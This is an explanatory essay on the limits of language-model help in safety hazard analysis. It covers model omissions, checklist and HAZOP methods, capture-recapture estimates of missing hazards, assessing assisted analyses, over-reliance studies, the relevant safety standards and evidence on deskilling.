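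A model may also stop before it has found every hazard. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on program files with different numbers of security weaknesses. In files written in C, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the weaknesses when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. Almost everything it reported was correct, so a reviewer who checked only the reported weaknesses would think the model was reliable and would miss more than half of the weaknesses in the files with nine.

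Newer models had replaced most of these by late 2026 and may do better. Still, the analyst has good reason not to accept a second model's statement that a hazard list is complete. Its specific suggestions are more useful, because the analyst can check whether "paint thinner stored beside the burner" applies to this cupboard.

### Writing down what the list should contain

Fox and colleagues tried several ways to make the GPT model better at finding omissions. They changed the wording, asked eight times and combined the answers, and had software rewrite the instructions, but none of these produced a usable check under the original settings. Giving the model more room to reason helped somewhat, but it helped even more with finding wrong statements, so the gap between the two grew.

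A different procedure worked better. The model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked separately whether each one was in the note. This replaces "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" Fox and colleagues built two versions:

- In one, a model listed the facts without seeing the note, and another step graded how serious each fact was. The system flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones.
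- In the other, the model listed and checked the facts within a single request, with plenty of room to reason. It caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Both versions still missed most of the omissions, although they caught more of the critical ones (40% and 59%).

The separate answers mattered more than the list of facts. When the model received the list but gave the note one overall score, the improvement was only about a third as large. Averaging the separate answers also hid omissions, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. At the same rate of false alarms, averaging caught 7.6% of the flawed notes in one set, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. A hazard list that covers "95% of expected items" could similarly omit carbon monoxide.

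To use this procedure on the water heater, the analyst, before opening the hazard table, would list what it should cover. The list might include every source of energy, every person who goes near the heater, and every past fault in the maintenance record. A colleague or a model would then give the row number for each item, or mark it absent.

Asking for a row number helps when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere. When this happened in a note, one of Fox and colleagues' two versions caught 7% of the omissions and the other caught none. In a hazard table, the relief valve might appear as the safeguard against overheating, so a quick reader would think the table covered it, even if no row said that the valve can stick shut.

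The procedure will probably help less with hazards than with clinical notes, because a transcript contains the facts that belong in the note, while no document contains all the hazards of a heater. The procedure can find a powerful kitchen fan that is in the site notes but missing from the table, but it can't find a hazard that is missing from both the table and the list of expected items.

### Guide words and further causes

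A team can use a HAZOP to list expected items without already knowing the hazards. For the heater, the team might write down six quantities, such as the flow of gas, air, water and burnt gas, and apply four guide words to each. Each of the 24 combinations can have its own row, even if the entry ends up being "no hazard". "Less" burnt gas leaving the flue suggests a blockage. "Reverse", another standard guide word, suggests a fan drawing the gas back into the flat.

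If the team skips a combination, the empty row shows that nobody has considered it. Empty rows may help models too. Fox and colleagues describe AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models were good at spotting insertions and much worse at spotting deletions, but they made up much of the difference when the researchers marked each place where text was missing. Reviewers don't ordinarily know where to put such markers, but the grid of guide words provides the places in advance.

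The grid also suits models because they are better at judging one possibility than at producing a complete list. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on simple rules such as "contains a double letter", its F1 score was 0.93 for judging words one at a time and 0.67 for listing all the words that fitted. With reasoning switched on, both scores were about 0.98, but hazards don't follow such simple rules. The analyst could therefore ask the model about each of the 24 combinations separately. The answers would still need checking, because ChatGPT made many mistakes when Diemert and Weber asked it similar questions.

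The grid still covers only the quantities that someone wrote down, so it may have no row for tenants who turn up the thermostat. People can fill some of these gaps by thinking of further causes before they judge how complete the list is. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) studied this by showing hospitality managers a fault tree of reasons a restaurant might fail. Like the students and mechanics in the car experiment, the managers gave too little weight to missing branches, but extending the tree themselves reduced the error. This fits Russo and Kolzow's later finding that people neglect missing causes mainly because those causes don't come to mind.

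Ofir's experiments suggest that asking for many more hazards at once can backfire. A narrower request, such as one for two ways a repair could leave the heater unsafe, is easier to answer and directs attention to a part of the system that the list may not cover. The analyst should add the new hazards to the table so that the next person doesn't have to rediscover them.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

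None of these methods shows how many hazards are still missing, but two independent lists can give a rough estimate through capture-recapture, a method from ecology. A biologist catches 50 fish, tags them and puts them back, then later catches 40, of which 10 have tags. The first catch seems to have included a quarter of the fish in the lake, so the lake has about 200.

With hazards, each list is a catch. If one list has *n₁* real hazards, the other has *n₂*, and they share *m*, the estimated total is

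*N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*

Suppose an analyst finds 18 hazards in the water heater, a model working separately finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The model found 12 of the analyst's 18, or two thirds. If its 24 are also two thirds of all the hazards, the total is 36. The merged list has 18 + 24 − 12 = 30 hazards, so about 6 are on neither list.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method needs only the number of defects found by each inspector alone and the number found by both. With a little algebra, these give the number that nobody found:

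estimated missing hazards = (only on the first list × only on the second list) / on both lists

Here, that is 6 × 12 / 12 = 6.

If the analyst reads the model's list first, the estimated number of missing hazards can fall even though fewer hazards have been found. Suppose the analyst still lists 18 hazards, but 16 of them match the model's. The estimated number missing is now 2 × 8 / 16 = 1. The merged list has shrunk from 30 hazards to 26, yet it looks almost complete, with an estimated total of 27. If the analyst had copied every entry from the model, the estimated number missing would be zero.

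Even with independent lists, an estimate from so few hazards is rough. Many statisticians use a small correction that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 35.5 instead of 36 in the first example. The usual formula for sampling error gives a standard deviation of about 3.8, so the number of missing hazards could easily be anywhere from none to about a dozen.

### How many weaknesses did the security testers miss?

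The penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues provides larger numbers. The 20 testers who had a model found 104 distinct weaknesses, the 20 who worked without one found 62, and 46 were common to both groups. The estimated total is 104 × 62 / 46, or about 140, with a range of about 125 to 155 from sampling error. The two groups found 120 between them, so by this estimate they missed about 20. The assisted group found an estimated 74% of all the weaknesses and 87% of the known ones, and the unassisted group found 44% and 52%.

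Yu and colleagues' run of the model alone allows a rough check on the estimate of 140. Of the model's 22 findings, 8 were new and 14 were already among the testers' 120. Treating the testers' combined list as one catch and the model's list as the other gives 120 × 22 / 14, or about 189. This suggests that 140 may be too low, but the second estimate rests on a single run and could be far off.

### Why a small estimate may be wrong

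The formula treats every hazard as equally easy to find, but some are obvious and others are obscure. Suppose a system has 20 obvious hazards, which the analyst and the model each have a 90% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. They work independently. On average, each list will have 20 hazards, with about 16.4 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24, and the merged list already has nearly 24. The analysis looks finished, although about 16 of the 40 hazards are missing.

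The mistake happens because nearly all the shared entries are obvious hazards. The overlap is evidence that obvious hazards are likely to be listed, but the formula assumes that obscure ones are just as likely to be. Real hazards probably also vary in how obvious they are, since manuals are more likely to mention a blocked flue than a new kitchen fan.

The estimate leaves out any hazard that neither the analyst nor the model could have found. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in software. Volunteers were shortening a very long computer-checked proof by deleting items that no other file used, but 96.5% of the items that met this test were used within their own file, which the test did not check. No statistical correction can recover uses that a search never covers, so Takamatsu and colleagues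 had to count them directly. Similarly, if neither the analyst's list nor the model's covers maintenance, the analyst has to examine it directly.

The two lists also have to be independent. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) warns that independence is often doubtful and that a wrong assumption about it biases the estimate. Even if an analyst never sees the model's list, the two lists may not be independent, because the analyst may have learned from the same textbooks the model was trained on.

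Two models are even less likely to be independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models judged 84 cases that another model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. These models were scoring text, not listing hazards, but if models also leave out the same hazards, comparing two models' lists will make the combined list look more complete than it is.

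### What makes the estimate too large

Some errors increase the estimate instead. The table shows how the water heater result changes.

| Situation | Analyst | Model | Shared | Estimated total | Listed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 18 | 24 | 12 | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Analyst saw the model's list first | 18 | 24 | 16 | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| Three matches overlooked | 18 | 24 | 9 | 48 | 33 | 15 |
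| Eight false entries removed from the model's list | 18 | 16 | 12 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

The analyst's "fan pulls fumes back" and the model's "flue gas spillage under negative pressure" describe the same hazard, but the different wording makes the match easy to overlook. Counting them as different hazards raises the estimated number of unlisted hazards from 6 to 15. Treating two different hazards as the same one lowers the estimate.

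False entries are a particular problem with models. An invented hazard lengthens the model's list but is unlikely to match anything on the analyst's, so it inflates the estimated total number of hazards. Takamatsu and colleagues explain that ecologists have the same problem when errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody ever catches again. If one list has no false entries, the estimate equals the true number divided by the share of correct entries on the other list. In one of their tests, 81.8% of a text search's matches were correct, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number, as expected from this rule.

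Someone should therefore strike out the false hazards before doing the calculation, using a rule agreed in advance. The choice of rule can greatly change how many remain. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a model checked possible errors in clinical notes. It accepted 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

The estimate is also too large when the analyst and the model divide up the work. If the model covers the ordinary faults, the analyst concentrates on the building, and the two lists share only 4 hazards, the formula gives a total of 108. Takamatsu and colleagues mention an earlier study with this problem. It used two computer searches to find citations in mathematics textbooks, one by label and one by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, because an author usually needs only one of the two. The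 analyst should use capture-recapture only for parts of the system that both lists were meant to cover fully.

### Evidence from software inspections

Software engineers have used this method for decades to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. Takamatsu and colleagues trace this use to Eick and colleagues (1992), who applied it to 13 review sessions of software requirements and designs. Nobody knew the true number of defects in those documents, so Eick and colleagues could not check how accurate the estimates were.

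Briand and colleagues later ran a stronger test, using data from two experiments in which 12 and 13 professionals inspected requirements documents. Each of the four documents contained 15 to 29 known defects, which people had made while writing it or had found later in development, so the researchers could compare the estimates with the known totals. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Briand and colleagues recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, which needs more inspectors than the simple formula does.

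*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. One analyst and one model make only two, and three more sessions with the same model would not make up the difference, because separate sessions tend to return the same ideas. Four people who each write a list before seeing the model's would give a much better estimate. Few teams will want to pay for that on a domestic water heater, but the cost may be easier to justify on a chemical plant.

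With only two lists, a large estimate is a good reason to keep looking, once someone has removed the false entries and checked the matches. Copied entries and shared blind spots can make the estimate small, so a small estimate isn't a good reason to stop. The hazards that appear on only one list can show where to look next. If all six hazards that only the analyst listed involve the tenants, the model's list probably omits other hazards involving people in the building, and the analyst is likely to find more by visiting the flat again than by asking the model again.

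## Judging an assisted analysis from outside

A company often has to show its hazard analysis to someone who took no part in it, such as a certification body or a customer. Siddique points out that two FMEA tables can look identical to this assessor even if engineers worked out the failure modes in one themselves, using a model only for formatting, and in the other accepted the failure modes a model proposed without looking for more.

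Alexander (2026) argues in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* that a team does a safety analysis to learn something new about the system, not to produce hazard lists and fault trees. In his view, nobody can judge from the document alone how much the team learned.

An assessor can check the hazard table itself by choosing one part of the water heater, listing its hazards without looking at the table, and then comparing the two. If the assessor finds ten hazards around the flue and the table lacks four of them, the table is poor, whoever wrote it. But a good match wouldn't show that the engineers understand the heater. Someone who copied "kitchen fan draws burnt gas into the flat" from a model may not realise that new, tighter windows would make the problem worse. The assessor could test this by asking what would change if the landlord replaced the windows.

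Spot checks and interviews take time, so they can cover only a small part of a large analysis. A record of how the team worked helps the assessor decide which part to examine.

### Questions for the team

Siddique suggests three questions:

- Which order of work did the team use for each part of the analysis?
- If the model went first, is there evidence that it is good enough at comparable tasks for the result to be no worse than an analyst's own?
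- Where did the listed hazards come from?

The first and third questions are easy to answer if the team kept notes. They matter because the list can't cover more than the model found if people only edited the model's entries.

The second is much harder. Siddique's threshold for "good enough" comes from formulas whose inputs nobody has measured. It is more practical for the assessor to ask for the model's results on one of the company's own unpublished analyses. If the company has never run such a test, the assessor should start the spot checks with the parts the model worked on before the analysts did.

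Reviewers can also ask what the team rejected and why, because a finished table doesn't show a real hazard that someone struck out. Finally, they can ask how long people spent. Nobody can check 200 entries properly in half an hour, although a short time doesn't prove that the work was careless.

### A sample record

Everything in this record is invented. The analyst divided the water heater into two parts and used a different order of work for each.

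| Part | Order of work | Model's proposals kept | Hazards only the analyst listed | Analyst's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner, valves and sensors | Model-first | 23 of 24 | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Flue, cupboard and residents | Independent lists | 9 of 15 | 8 | 5 hours, with a visit |

The record also has a line for every proposal, including the rejected ones. These are five of them.

| Proposed hazard | First proposed by | Decision | Reason given |
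|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor reads low | Model | Kept | "Agreed" |
| Gas valve stays open in a power cut | Model | Rejected | Manual: valve closes when it loses power |
| Kitchen fan draws burnt gas into the flat | Analyst | Kept | Saw the fan; no flue test since the tenants fitted it |
| Cleaner keeps solvents beside the burner | Model | Kept | Found two tins in the cupboard |
| Bird's nest blocks the flue | Model | Rejected | "Unlikely" |

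In the first part, the analyst spent an average of 50 seconds on each proposal, accepted all but one and added nothing. This could mean that the analyst accepted the draft without scrutiny or that the list of standard faults was good, so the assessor should spot-check this part before drawing a conclusion. The rejected gas valve is mildly reassuring because the analyst looked up a fact in the manual, whereas "Agreed" gives the assessor nothing to check.

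A hazard isn't less credible because it came from a model. The model suggested solvents, for example, and the analyst then found the tins. The bird's nest should go back on the list, because being unlikely isn't a reason to remove a hazard.

The "first proposed by" column is much more informative for the second part than for the first. When the analyst reads the model's list before writing anything, nobody can know which of those hazards the analyst would have thought of anyway.

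A team could also fill in the reasons the night before the assessment, or ask a model to write them. The assessor should therefore ask for the files behind the record: the analyst's own list, saved before they opened the model's, and the model's complete output with the prompt. Even with these files, the assessor can't rule out that the analyst consulted another chatbot first.

The record need not take long. At half a minute per line, recording the model's 39 proposals would add about 20 minutes to more than five hours of work. Nobody seems to have tested whether assessors reach better judgements with such records.

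### Signs of over-reliance in interaction logs

Software can also record how people work with a model. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot. They had instructed the chatbot to give some plausible but false information and to defend it if challenged.

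Participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. For the summary and the trip, over-reliance was measured as the share of planted errors that ended up in a person's answer. For the ranking, it was measured as how much worse the person did with the chatbot than without it.

Liu and colleagues cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and had software group similar ones. Of the 154 groups, 54 passed the consistency tests, and 18 of those had clearly high or low over-reliance. The researchers then read typical stretches and described five patterns.

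| Behaviour | People who relied too much | People who relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text |
| Starting (summary and trip) | No distinct pattern | Read the task carefully first |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
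| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly and pasted a large block | Corrected particular words and phrases |
| Doubting (ranking) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No distinct pattern |

The last pattern is the most surprising, since questioning a chatbot looks careful. One participant discussed a disagreement with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". An analyst can therefore check an answer by looking in the manual or the cupboard, but not by asking the model whether it is sure.

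Liu and colleagues do not report how accurately these signs identify someone who relies too much, and they acknowledge having too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. Some patterns come from very few people (nine, for the pausing). The time limit may also have encouraged shortcuts. An assessor could treat frequent pasting as a reason to look more closely at an analysis, but not to reject it.

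The study also has a more basic limit for hazard work, because its planted errors were false statements, not omissions. A person who copied a correct but incomplete summary would have scored perfectly, but in a hazard analysis that summary could have left out carbon monoxide. Analysts who learn that someone is counting their pastes can also retype the text instead.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers developed the usual measures of reliance for simpler AI systems, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. One measure, the weight of advice, is the fraction of the way a person moves from their first answer to the advice. If an analyst rates a likelihood at 4, sees the model's 2 and settles on 3, the weight is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or 0.5. This works for risk scores if the analyst writes down a score before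 seeing the model's.

Counting how often an analyst accepts the model's suggestions doesn't work for a hazard list, because the analyst might reject every entry the model proposed and still search only in the model's categories. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a model can influence how people frame a problem over a long conversation without their accepting its advice at any single moment. They propose several other measures, including how much of the model's text people change, how its influence develops from one turn to the next, and how often people check its claims.

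The amount of changed text could easily mislead an assessor. An analyst can reword "sensor reads low" as "thermistor under-reports" without checking anything, while one who tested the sensor might leave the entry as it was.

Their proposal for controlled studies with planted errors looks more useful. A company could take a finished analysis, remove three real hazards, add three false ones, and give the result to analysts as a model's draft. Unlike the chatbot experiment, this would show whether the analysts notice omissions. The study should be a separate exercise, so that no real system ends up with a hazard missing from its table.

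### What the standards ask

Part 8 of ISO 26262, an established safety standard for road vehicles, has rules for software tools. It requires a company to consider whether a fault in a tool could introduce or hide an error, and how likely the company is to prevent or catch that error. If the company is very likely to do so, the tool needs no further qualification. Otherwise the company needs evidence, such as test results, that the tool is dependable.

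Part 3 of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, classifies tools by how they can affect the finished software. A compiler, which produces the code that runs on the controller, must meet much stricter requirements than a text editor. A chatbot that drafts a hazard table seems closer to the text editor, even though if it misses a hazard, nobody might design a safeguard against it.

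Siddique objects that such rules address whether a tool works correctly, not how it affects the person using it. For example, a plausible but incomplete hazard list is not a malfunction in the usual sense. Siddique proposes that companies qualify the whole way of working instead of the tool.

This criticism is partly unfair to ISO 26262, because the chance of catching an error depends on the process around the tool. A company could reasonably treat the same model differently depending on whether its list goes straight into the table or an analyst has already made an independent list. Other parts of the two standards also deal with people. ISO 26262 calls for an independent review of the hazard analysis, and IEC 61508 requires people to be competent for their work.

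But the criticism is right about an important weakness. A company can argue that the model needs no qualification because an engineer reviews everything it writes and is likely to catch errors. That may be true of false entries, but the argument is weak for omissions, since the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most of the omissions in them. Neither standard seems to address who made the first list. The editions Siddique cites date from 2018 and 2010, before chatbots could draft one.

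A newer document, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, deals with AI directly and was a committee draft in early 2026. Its scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. Hazard identification normally comes before those steps, and the scope doesn't mention it by name. Siddique thinks the draft's annex on AI-based software tools has the same weakness, because it treats each output as correct or incorrect and then addresses whether people can catch the incorrect ones.

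Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets out its approach to AI on a page dated December 2025. Employers must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. The page does not discuss risk assessments written by AI, but HSE is aware of them. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, HSE's 2025 research identified more than 250 current and potential uses of AI, including generative tools for risk assessment, and highlighted risks such as over-reliance and loss of skill.

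British employers must also get help from a competent person, which HSE defines partly by training and experience. *AI and health and safety*, by another law firm, Ashfords, takes this to mean that the person may use technology but can't be replaced by it. This is a lawyer's interpretation, not a ruling. It also assumes that the person stays competent, which may depend on how years of working with a model affect an analyst's skill.

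### Skill after a period with AI

The best evidence on how AI assistance affects skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish endoscopists who had started using such a system for some examinations. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards.

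The AI may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system was introduced, so a heavier workload could be responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as a reason for further research and not as an established effect.

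A Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
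|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The differences between the first and last periods could be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out a real loss. For the experienced group, a rough conversion of the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. That group also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so its members may not have relied on the system enough to lose anything.

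The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people stop using AI. Most safety teams would be closer to the Polish case, because their analysts would use a model on nearly every project and occasionally have to work without it.

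Neither result gives a reliable estimate for hazard analysts. An endoscopist examines hundreds of patients a year, while an analyst may complete only a few large analyses. Because analysts already get so little practice, those who have a model write the first draft could lose skill faster or take longer to recover it.

Nobody seems to have measured this in safety engineers. The brainstorming and Farsight experiments pointed in opposite directions, and neither tested people months later.

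HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to take a survey on how they use AI in safety-related work. 65% of respondents to another survey, by the software company Wolters Kluwer (2026), named over-reliance as a key risk. But surveys can't replace a test of skill, because people may not notice their own skill fading.

### Testing analysts without the model

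Every six months, an organisation could have its analysts list the hazards of a small, unfamiliar system without using a language model, and compare their lists with one compiled by several experts. Half of the analysts would start with one system and half with another, then swap at the next test. Otherwise, worse results on a harder second system could be mistaken for a loss of skill.

We can't learn much from a single analyst's score. Suppose the experts' list has 40 hazards, and an analyst's chance of finding each one falls from 60% to 50%, so the expected score drops from 24 to 20. Even if the analyst finds or misses each hazard independently, the difference between two tests has a standard deviation of about 4.4 hazards, so a drop of 4 could easily be due to chance. For the average of ten analysts, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and chance would be unlikely to produce the same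 drop. The test is therefore better for judging a team's working habits than for deciding whether one person is still competent.

Analysts' skills also change for reasons other than the model. Junior staff normally improve with experience, so a steady score could mean that the model has kept them from improving. A large organisation could have some analysts keep working mostly without a model and compare the two groups. The tests should also continue for years. Siddique suspects that a model influences people strongly at first, that they then learn to compensate, and that they may later become complacent. If so, a good result after six months could be misleading.

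Teams that use independent or person-first lists already produce an unaided analysis on every project. If they save the analyst's first list, they can track what share of the final hazards it contained. A falling share could be an early sign of lost skill, but it could also mean that the company has bought a better model, which adds more hazards to the final list. The six-monthly test would help to tell the two apart and also give the analyst some practice at starting from a blank page.
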